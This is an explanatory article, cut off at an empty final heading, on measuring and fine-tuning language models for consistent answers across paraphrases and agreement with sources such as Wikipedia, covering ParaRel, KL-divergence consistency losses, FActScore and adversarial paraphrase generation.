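# Fine-tuning language models for consistent answers and for agreement with external knowledge sources

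## What consistency and agreement with a source mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now use such models to look up facts, but the answer can change when the user rewords the question, and it can contradict a reference work such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning is one way to reduce both faults. It means training an existing model further, which changes the model's internal numbers (its weights). Researchers have used it for this purpose since at least 2020, at first on small models that fill in blanks and more recently on chat models with billions of weights.

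*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that predicts a missing word, could name the maker of a car called the Nissan Livina Geniss. The model completed each sentence by choosing from a list of possible makers. It chose Nissan for "Nissan Livina Geniss is produced by ..." but Renault for both "Nissan Livina Geniss is created by ..." and "Nissan Livina Geniss, created by ...". The model could evidently produce the right answer, but it did so for only one of the three wordings.

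A paraphrase set is several wordings of one question that should all receive the same answer. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer across such a set, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy is how often the answer is right. Answers can be consistent or inconsistent, and accurate or inaccurate, which gives four cases. BERT-large provides an example of each.

| Fact | Right answer | Answers to three wordings | Case |
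|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | consistent and right |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | consistent and wrong |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | inconsistent, sometimes right |
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | inconsistent, sometimes right |
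| Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | inconsistent, never right |

BERT-large gets three of these five facts right with the first wording, but one with each of the others. Only the Cardiff fact counts towards consistent accuracy, the share of facts that a model answers correctly under every wording in the test. Elazar and colleagues picked these rows as illustrations, so the proportions aren't representative, but the rows show how a test with a single wording can overstate a model's accuracy.

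A test that only tracks how much accuracy changes between wordings treats the Yahoo! Messenger and iCloud questions alike, because accuracy is zero under every wording for both. Chatterjee and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, according to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025). A user who asks about iCloud twice will notice that something is wrong because the answers differ, but one who asks about Yahoo! Messenger twice will get the same wrong answer and have no such warning.

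Consistent wrong answers are not rarer in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to each question, sampled 15 more at random, and called an error self-consistent when all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. The study used only one wording of each question, so it tested a property closely related to paraphrase consistency, not paraphrase consistency itself.

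Deciding whether two answers agree also takes care. When asked for a neighbour of Albania in three wordings, BERT-large named Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Greece and Kosovo are both correct. Elazar and colleagues left questions with several right answers out of their consistency score, because different answers to them can all be correct. Full sentences can also mean much the same thing without sharing a word, as "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" do. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and compares the meanings of answers instead of matching their words.

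### Collapse

A model that answers "Microsoft" to every question is perfectly consistent. Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline, which always gives the most common answer for each type of fact. It is 100% consistent but right about 23% of the time. Any training method that rewards only consistency can lead to collapse, where the model becomes consistent by giving the same answer, or an empty one, to different questions.

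In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every image, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added a penalty for wrong answers. On 158 questions, the share of answers that flipped between wordings dropped from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

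### Agreement with a source

Penalizing a model for wrong answers requires a standard for deciding which answers are wrong. The standard is usually a knowledge source, such as a fact database, Wikipedia, or web pages retrieved by a search system. Agreement with the source is then used as a substitute for truth, which works only where the source is right.

A model trained on a source can agree with it and still be wrong. For example, a Wikipedia table of the dukes of Châtellerault dates the creation of François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title to the year he was born, 23 years before he received the duchy in 1515. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* and estimate how common contradictions are. They drew 700 short factual statements at random from English Wikipedia, used an AI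 tool to search the rest of it for contradictions, and confirmed 23 by hand, or 3.3% (range 1.6% to 5.0%). They treat this figure as a lower bound because the tool can miss contradictions. The count also excludes errors that no other article contradicts.

The problem also affects the data that researchers train and test on. In FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contains evidence against 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. A correct answer can also disagree with a source. For example, Greece and Kosovo both border Albania, but neither matched the single answer in T-REx, the collection of facts behind Elazar and colleagues' test.

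### Why people who work on honest AI want both

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for what AI systems may assert. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They prioritize truthfulness, partly because it is unclear how to read a model's beliefs, or whether it has any, and partly because a system with an incentive to state a falsehood could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. Checking statements against the world avoids both problems, and agreement with a good source is about the closest a training run can get to computing such a check. They also note that a system that believes nothing and states nothing trivially meets both definitions, so usefulness has to be a goal too. Fine-tuning for consistency or agreement with a source also risks producing empty answers.

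A user who doubts an answer can ask follow-up questions about the same point from different angles and check whether the replies fit together, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. This relies on the model's mistakes being at least partly independent of one another, and training for consistency reduces that independence. If training changes the answers Nissan, Renault, Renault to three Renaults, the user no longer sees the disagreement that would have been a warning. Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in software that detects errors by sampling several answers and measuring how much they vary. It did well on inconsistent errors but roughly no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. Consistency alone can therefore leave a user worse off than before, which seems to be the best reason for wanting both consistency and agreement with a source.

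### How training changes the answers

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To answer a question, the software takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. (BERT fills a gap in the middle of a sentence instead, but it also assigns probabilities to candidate words.) Before fine-tuning, the model learns these probabilities by predicting a great deal of human writing. This training rewards the model for imitating that writing, including its misconceptions. For example, Evans and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, answering that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

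Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of desired answers. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, so the loss shrinks as that answer becomes more likely. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses this method to make models more robust to rewording. It generates paraphrases of a question that are likely to make a model answer incorrectly, discards those that change the meaning, and pairs each of the rest with the original correct answer. Each training example in *RoParQ* (2025) contains a question and a paraphrase of it, and the instruction tells the model to restate the question and verify that its choice of answer stays the same.

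Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The usual method in this literature is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Hejabi and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2024), who sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them for format and correctness, and used the scores to build the pairs.

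Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's outputs, but no example answers to copy. The model generates text with some randomness, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. This process repeats, so what the model learns depends on how its outputs are scored. Evans and colleagues warned that rewards based on clicks or sales could unintentionally lead models to produce falsehoods, while rewards based on careful ratings of truth could make them more truthful.

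All three methods can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to run them with fewer resources. Suppose one of the model's weight tables is 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers. LoRA freezes the table and adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000. Training changes only the 128,000 numbers in the thin tables. The 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan used rank 16 in five layers of MedGemma-4B and trained 4.38 million weights, about 0.10% of the model.

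One more tool recurs, a measure of how far two sets of answer probabilities differ. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q give the probabilities of each possible answer a under two wordings, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

with the sum running over all the answers. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate. It also depends on the order, because the first set of probabilities does the weighting, so many researchers compute it both ways and add or average the results.

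Sadanandan and Behzadan give two wordings of a question about the same X-ray. For "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), MedGemma's scores work out to a 99.98% probability of "Yes" against "No". For "Is pleural fluid present?", the probability is about 35%, so the answer changes to "No". With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between the two is about 1.05 in one direction and 5.05 in the other, for an average of about 3.05. A consistency loss is a training penalty based on a number like this average. If training moves both wordings to 99.98% "Yes", the penalty falls almost to zero even if the patient has no effusion, which is how collapse can occur.

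### Changing the weights or changing the question

Some methods address the same faults without changing the model's weights. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt. Evans and colleagues point out that this shifts much of the problem to building reliable sources. Prompting changes the instructions, while voting asks the question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Raj and colleagues combine prompting and voting in a method called Ask-to-Choose. The model answers several paraphrases of a question, then chooses from a list of its own answers and a "don't know" option. They report accuracy gains of up to 47% on questions about common misconceptions.

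Hejabi and colleagues object that such methods require extra computation and leave the model itself inconsistent. Voting does require more computation, since asking a question in ten wordings means generating ten answers. Whether the remaining inconsistency matters depends on the use. It may not matter for a service that can run the model ten times per question. Training requires the extra computation only once, but it risks damaging answers that were fine before.

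### How far a test lies from the training data

A model that has learned to treat two particular sentences alike may not have learned anything more general. To interpret a fine-tuning experiment, we therefore need to know how its test questions differ from its training questions. This difference is the transfer distance, which has five steps.

1. New wording: the test uses phrasings that training left out. Hejabi and colleagues trained on 5 or 10 prompt formats for a task and tested on formats they had held back.
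2. New entity: the type of question stays the same and its subject changes. A model trained on several wordings of "What is the capital of Wales?" would face the same wordings about Albania.
3. New relation: the type of fact changes. Elazar and colleagues trained on three relations (a work's original language, what a thing is named after, and the network that first aired a programme) and tested on 25 others.
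4. New dataset: the questions come from a collection that somebody else built. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained on questions about one set of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, and also tested on another, PadChest.
5. New domain: the subject matter itself changes. Evans and colleagues imagine a system trained to be truthful about politics that then faces number theory.

This order is rough, since a new dataset usually brings new wordings and entities and may also bring new relations. Still, gains often shrink at later steps. In the X-ray experiment, training cut flips by about 70% on MIMIC-CXR but by about 43% (from 13.6% to 7.8%) on PadChest, although both collections belong to the same branch of medicine. General benchmarks are least informative about the last step. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a widely used test of common misconceptions, warns that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised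 domain.

"New" here means absent from the fine-tuning set. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so its training text may already have included such a fact many times, and a gain on that fact may come from more reliable recall of what the model had already learned.

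## How consistency and agreement are measured

The BERT-large answers about cars and capitals came from ParaRel, a test that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. Several later consistency measures reuse its scores or correct its faults.

### ParaRel

ParaRel contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. A pattern is a sentence with two gaps, such as "X originally aired on Y". Each question replaces X with a subject, such as *Seinfeld*, and the model fills in Y. Each relation has 2 to 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63.

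Elazar and colleagues drew their patterns from four sources. They started with one pattern per relation from LAMA, a 2019 test of language models' factual knowledge. They added paraphrases from LPAQA, an automatically generated collection, after discarding incorrect ones. Then they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact and extracted more patterns by hand. They wrote the rest themselves. Two other experts corrected the whole list and removed any pattern they couldn't agree on.

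To check the paraphrases, graduate students compared 156 new patterns with the original pattern for the same relation, and also judged 61 pairs that were not paraphrases. Their judgments matched the expected ones for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers asked the students to recheck any answer that didn't match.

As in the Nissan example, the model chooses from a list of the answers that the fact database contains for that relation, such as cities for birthplaces. Without the list, it might finish a sentence about where a programme aired with "tv", which is good English but not the name of a network. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the list makes the task easier, and argue that a model that is inconsistent here would be even less consistent with a free choice.

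Accuracy, consistency and consistent accuracy are averaged over the 31 relations where a question has only one right answer. Accuracy is computed from the original LAMA pattern alone. Consistency is the share of pattern pairs that receive the same answer.

BERT-large had 48.1% accuracy, 61.1% consistency and 29.5% consistent accuracy. It got 65.7% of facts right under at least one pattern, but for more than half of those facts it gave a wrong answer under at least one other. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). Consistency varied widely between relations, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

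The most-common-answer baseline was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Its consistent accuracy was also 23.1%, because its answer never changes. Three of the seven models had lower consistent accuracy, including RoBERTa-large, a retrained version of BERT, at 22.5%. Even consistent accuracy, the strictest of the three scores, therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, because a model that ignores the subject of the question could score 23%.

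### The agreement formula

Suppose a model sees five wordings of a question about where the painter Anne Redpath died, and answers Edinburgh three times, London once and Glasgow once. Five wordings make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Only the three pairs among the Edinburgh answers agree, so the score is 3/10, or 0.3. In general, if c(a) is the number of wordings that received answer a, and n is the number of wordings, then

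consistency = Σ c(a) · (c(a) − 1) / ( n · (n − 1) ),

with the sum running over the different answers. Here that is 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.3. The score falls quickly as answers diverge:

| Votes for each answer | Agreeing pairs out of 10 | Consistency | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4, 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
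| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If one answer out of five differs from the rest, it lowers consistency from 100% to 60%, so a score of 60% is less alarming than it sounds. The formula also gives different scores to a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split, although the most common answer has the same share in both.

Some agreement is luck. On a yes-or-no question, two coin tosses match half the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this. They take the probability P that a model meets a requirement, such as giving matching verdicts under two wordings, and compare it with the probability P₀ of meeting it by chance:

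ρ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

For two verdicts that should match, P₀ is 0.5, so a raw score of 0.75 becomes 0.5 and random guessing scores zero. The correction doesn't detect collapse, since a model that is certain of "Yes" under every wording still scores 1. It also penalizes uncertainty. A model that gives "Yes" a 50% probability under both wordings scores zero, even though the KL divergence between its two answer distributions is zero.

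### ParaRel*, model size and retrieval

ParaRel assumes that each question has one right answer, but some have more than one. The database lists both Sony and Nintendo as makers of the SNES-CD, a prototype games console. It also contains the Audi R8 twice, because a race car and a sports car share the name. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues removed such duplicates in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023). They also dropped the official-language relation, because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. The revised test, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, down from 23,097.

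BERT-large scored almost the same on ParaRel* as on the original, so the duplicates can't explain its low consistency. Hagström and colleagues then tested larger models from Meta's LLaMA family, and Atlas, which is much smaller than LLaMA and retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages for each question.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
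| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, 330 million weights, retrieval off | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base, retrieval on | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large, 880 million weights, retrieval on | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised its consistency by four points, while turning on retrieval raised Atlas-base's by 14. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had adapted Atlas to work without retrieved passages. A better comparison is BERT-large, which is slightly larger than Atlas-base and learned mainly from Wikipedia. It was also 14 points less consistent than Atlas-base with retrieval. Atlas's advantage seems to come partly from its search component, which usually finds similar passages for different wordings of a query.

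Retrieval helped less with consistent accuracy. Atlas-base only matched the largest LLaMA on this measure, and of the facts it got right under the original pattern, it got nearly half wrong under at least one other pattern.

ParaRel* still has faults that affect the consistency score. It requires answers to match exactly, so "Glasgow" and "Scotland" count as a disagreement about a birthplace, even though a city and its country don't contradict each other under Elazar and colleagues' definition. Twelve of the 30 relations have overlapping answers like these. Some patterns produce awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh". In nine relations, more than a fifth of the subjects contain the answer, as in "Nokia N9 produced by Nokia", and a model can get these right by copying a word. Hagström and colleagues found that all these features changed consistency in every model they tested, so a ParaRel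 score partly measures how well a model handles awkward sentences.

### Recent models under any wording and under all

Chat models answer in free text, so a list of permitted words no longer works. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on reworded questions from four benchmarks. Two of these, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, are factual. SimpleQA consists of short questions with one checkable answer each. The models always output the most probable token, so changes in the answers came from the wording, not from random sampling. Other language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

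The table gives the share of questions that each model got right with the original wording, with at least one wording, and with every wording.

| Model | SimpleQA: original | any | all | TruthfulQA: original | any | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 52.3% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
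| Qwen-3 8B | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 47.4% | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |

Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4.1 did best on both benchmarks. Of the SimpleQA questions it answered correctly under at least one wording, it answered only about half correctly under every wording. Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, and letting a model write out its reasoning first helped further, but neither eliminated the inconsistency.

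Faghih and colleagues read the "any" figure as evidence of knowledge that a model has but can't always produce, since it is unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. This argument is convincing for questions with thousands of possible answers, but weaker where only a few are plausible, because a model that changes its guess when the wording changes will sometimes hit the right one.

The gap also depends on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right under each wording, it gets 59% of questions right under every wording when there are five, but only 35% when there are ten. The "any" figure rises as wordings are added. Consistent accuracy is therefore comparable between studies only if they used similar numbers of wordings, whereas average pairwise agreement doesn't systematically change with the number of wordings.

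### Other ways to compare answers

A researcher can also measure consistency by computing accuracy separately for each wording and reporting the spread, as *RoParQ* does. This takes little effort and doesn't require judging whether two answers match, but gains and losses on different questions cancel out. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when Faghih and colleagues replaced its original result on each question with its most common result across wordings. Their flip rates imply that the result changed on 31 of the 405 questions, with 18 going from right to not right and 13 going the other way.

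Comparing grades question by question avoids the cancelling but still misses disagreements among wrong answers, like those about iCloud. In the Anne Redpath example, London and Glasgow are both graded "incorrect", so the answers split 3–2 instead of 3–1–1 and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Faghih and colleagues measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the smallest Qwen-3 model was given two randomly drawn wordings of a problem, its numerical answers differed 42% of the time, but their grades differed 23% of the time.

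Some papers measure agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a question get the same answer, and let the same wording be drawn twice. This makes models look more consistent, because a wording always agrees with itself. If the answers to five wordings split 3–1–1, agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44 with repeats and 0.3 without them. Two papers can therefore report different consistency for identical answers.

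Text overlap takes the least computation of the ways to compare full-sentence answers. A common version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two answers share. It misses agreement when the answers use different words, and it can miss a contradiction, because "it is safe to drive" and "it is not safe to drive" differ by only one word. Raj and colleagues had three volunteers mark whether pairs of answers to 100 paraphrased TruthfulQA questions meant the same thing. ROUGE-1 correlated with the volunteers' labels at only 0.26, and overlap between the names in the answers correlated at only 0.14.

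Measures that used a model as the judge matched the human labels much more closely. Raj and colleagues tried a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and its correlation with the labels was 0.73. Their best measure used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, then computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all answers fall into one group and grows as they spread across more groups. Its correlation with the labels had a magnitude of 0.83.

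Raj and colleagues point out that errors in judging whether two answers agree carry over into the consistency score. The score also depends heavily on the judging method. For the same answers from one GPT-3 model, their score was 15.6% with ROUGE-1, 35.5% with a classifier and 53.9% with a paraphrase detector.

To depend less on any single judge, Faghih and colleagues used four and kept a grade only when at least three agreed, including both GPT judges. Depending on the model, the TruthfulQA results in their main comparison cover between 343 and 419 of the 511 questions, probably because the judges disagreed about the rest. The results may therefore leave out questions with debatable answers, which models may answer least consistently.

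### Scoring longer answers against Wikipedia

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, so a single grade tells a reader little. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures agreement with a source claim by claim:

1. The model writes a longer answer, such as a short biography.
2. A person or another language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement.
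3. A person or a model compares each claim with Wikipedia and decides whether Wikipedia supports it.
4. The score for the answer is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The model's overall score is the average over the questions it answered.

For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford" makes four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year, her prizes and her post at Oxford. Wikipedia supports the first three, so the score is 3/4, or 75%.

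"Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 100% because its only claim is true, but a reader learns less from it than from the answer that scored 75%. The score is the fraction of stated claims that are true, so it doesn't penalize omissions. A vague answer can score just as well, and a model can also raise its score by adding safe claims, such as that Curie was a person. Refusals contain no claims, and FActScore leaves them out of the average, so a model that only writes about famous people and declines the rest could outscore one that attempts everybody.

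Short factual questions have the same problem, and Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results show how large it can be. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right and 50.0% wrong, and didn't attempt 11.7%. GPT-4o got 19.8% right and 24.4% wrong, and didn't attempt 55.8%. On attempted questions alone, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate (44.8% against 43.4%), although GPT-4.1 gave nearly twice as many right answers. Whether it is better to skip more questions, as GPT-4o did, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which accuracy on attempted questions doesn't measure.

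Counting only right answers can hide an increase in wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it, and reported better performance in six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined far fewer questions.

Refusals also inflate consistency. Llama-3.1 8B didn't attempt 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions. Its grade for the original wording differed from its most common grade on 2.6% of questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. It was consistent mainly because it answered almost nothing, which resembles collapse after training. Any report of consistency or of supported claims should include the share of questions the model answered and, for longer texts, the number of claims per answer.

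FActScore has two further limits. Its "not supported" label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. It also scores only one answer to one wording of a prompt, so a model can score high and still make different claims the next time someone asks.

### The quality of machine-written paraphrases

Experts wrote or checked every pattern in ParaRel. Newer tests need thousands of paraphrases, so language models write them and sometimes change the question's meaning. If "Who founded the company?" becomes "Who runs the company?", a different answer is correct, but the test counts it as an inconsistency.

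Faghih and colleagues generated their paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini. They kept only those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, that GPT-4.1-mini confirmed asked for the same thing, and that a separate classifier labeled as both implying the original and being implied by it. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

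Even a paraphrase error rate of a few percent can substantially affect a score that requires every wording to be answered correctly, because one bad paraphrase is enough to spoil the result for a question. GSM8K questions had about eight paraphrases each. If all the disagreements were over paraphrases that changed the meaning, and these fell at random, nearly half of the sets would contain at least one.

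Adding GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning gives a rough idea of how much bad paraphrases affect the results. For Llama-3 8B, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original result differed from the most common one fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter. That holds for the weaker models, but bad paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in the strongest ones.

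Paraphrases can also be too close to the original wording. *Hallucination-R1* (September 2026) compared several models as paraphrasers, using DeepSeek-V3, a large model, to judge whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning 98% of the time, but mostly by producing near copies, with an average diversity of 0.40. Qwen2.5-3B had an average diversity of 0.90 but kept the meaning only 65% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning in 96% of its own paraphrases, with an average diversity of 0.88.

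### A generator trained to find failures

*Hallucination-R1* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B to write paraphrases that make other models fail. In the first stage, a paraphrase earned a reward for keeping the meaning and, if it did, a further reward for differing from the other candidates in its group. In the second stage, it earned a reward only if it kept the meaning and made a question-answering model answer wrongly. The trained paraphraser kept the meaning 87% of the time, with an average diversity of 0.93.

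The test used questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording. On TruthfulQA, a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 48% of these questions, and at least one of five paraphrases did on 87%. The corresponding rates for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, were 6.2% and 14.6%. On SimpleQuestions, a set of simple questions about facts in a database, GPT-5's rates were higher, at 9.9% and 26.0%. The generator had trained on other SimpleQuestions items and only against Qwen2.5-3B, yet its paraphrases also worked on other models and datasets.

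These failure rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. The search also starts from questions the model got right once, and some of those answers were lucky guesses that are likely to fail on any second wording.

Much of the generator's advantage comes from writing valid paraphrases more often, since invalid ones can't count as failures. Against Llama-3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, training the generator raised the single-paraphrase failure rate from 34% to 55% and the share of valid paraphrases from 65% to 87%. Dividing the failure rate by the valid share gives a rough failure rate per valid paraphrase, which rose from about 53% to 63%. The trained generator's paraphrases do seem harder, but the increase is smaller than the rise in the single-paraphrase failure rate.

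DeepSeek-V3 judged whether meaning had changed, both during training and in the test. A generator trained with one judge may learn to make changes of meaning that the judge misses, and the test would count each of these as a failure of the model under test. *Hallucination-R1* reports extra validation of its judges but still lists judge error as a limitation.

*Hallucination-R1* also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the generator's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions items, then tested it with up to eight valid paraphrases per question from each of four generators. On paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, which wrote none of the training data, the share of SimpleQuestions items answered correctly under every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the share correct under every wording rose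 from 6.1% to 10.6%, and the share correct under at least one fell from 26.5% to 24.5%. Average accuracy across the paraphrases rose by 4.7 points on SimpleQuestions and 2.0 points on PopQA. Of the facts the model had previously got right under only some wordings, it became more reliable on some and stopped getting others right under any wording.

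## Training BERT to complete paraphrased facts alike

BERT learned by filling in blanks in ordinary text, and nothing in that training required it to give the same answer to two wordings of a fact. Elazar and colleagues illustrate this with Wikipedia and Reddit, which differ in style and may contradict each other. A model that predicts missing words does best by completing an encyclopedic sentence to match Wikipedia and a chatty one to match Reddit, even if the two completions conflict. Even when two patterns shared their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers about 21% of the time.

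The 2021 paper that introduced ParaRel also tried to correct this fault through training. The experiment was small, but its ablations (repeat runs with one component removed) help explain why the method worked.

### The consistency loss

During training, the software computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a tiny change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

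A loss that adds a penalty of 1 whenever the model's top answers to two paraphrases differ can't guide training, because its gradient is zero everywhere except where a top answer changes. Suppose that for "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ..." the model gives NBC a probability of 0.8 and ABC 0.2, and that for "*Seinfeld* premiered on ..." it gives NBC 0.45 and ABC 0.55. The top answers differ, so the penalty is 1. A small change to the weights might lower ABC's 0.55 to 0.549, but ABC would still be the top answer and the penalty would still be 1. The penalty drops to 0 only when NBC overtakes ABC.

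Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities instead of the top answers. For each pair of wordings, they computed the KL divergence in both directions and added the two numbers. If Qₙ is the model's set of answer probabilities under the nth wording, the consistency loss for one fact is

L_c = Σ [ KL(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ‖Qₙ) ],

with the sum running over every pair of wordings n and m. (The journal first printed the formula with some subscripts swapped, and *Erratum* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) corrects it.) A fact with two wordings contributes one pair, and a fact with ten contributes 45.

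Now suppose the second wording splits evenly, so that the probabilities for NBC and ABC are (0.8, 0.2) under one wording and (0.5, 0.5) under the other. With natural logarithms, the two directions are

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

and the loss is about 0.42. If a nudge moves the second wording to (0.51, 0.49), the loss falls to about 0.39. Small improvements now count, so the gradient has something to work with.

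The loss falls slightly further, to about 0.38, if the prediction for the first wording moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.79, 0.21). NBC is the right answer, so this change makes the model worse. The loss only measures the distance between the predictions for the two wordings, not which one is closer to the truth.

For the same reason, the loss doesn't penalize wrong answers that are consistent. If a model gives Renault, the wrong answer, 0.9 and Nissan 0.1 under both wordings of the question about the Nissan Livina Geniss, every ratio in the formula is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the loss is 0. A model that gives Nissan 0.95 under one wording and 0.6 under the other is right both times but has a loss of about 0.89. The formula also doesn't compare one car with another, so a model that answers "Renault" for every car, with the same confidence under every wording, has a loss of 0.

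Elazar and colleagues made two additions. First, they computed the probabilities only over the candidate answers for each relation, such as the list of television networks, and not over BERT's whole vocabulary. Most words in the vocabulary are irrelevant to the question, and leaving them out of the loss also helps to preserve what the model can already do. Second, they kept BERT's original training loss going alongside the new one. This language-modelling loss hides a word in a sentence and penalizes the model according to how little probability it gives to that word. The total was

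L = λ · L_c + L_MLM,

where L_MLM is the language-modelling loss and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss.

For the language-modelling loss, they tried both Wikipedia articles and the ParaRel sentences for the training relations, and the ParaRel sentences worked better. The paper doesn't specify which words they hid. If these included the answers, this part of the training taught BERT correct facts from T-REx, so the method taught facts as well as consistency.

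### Design and results

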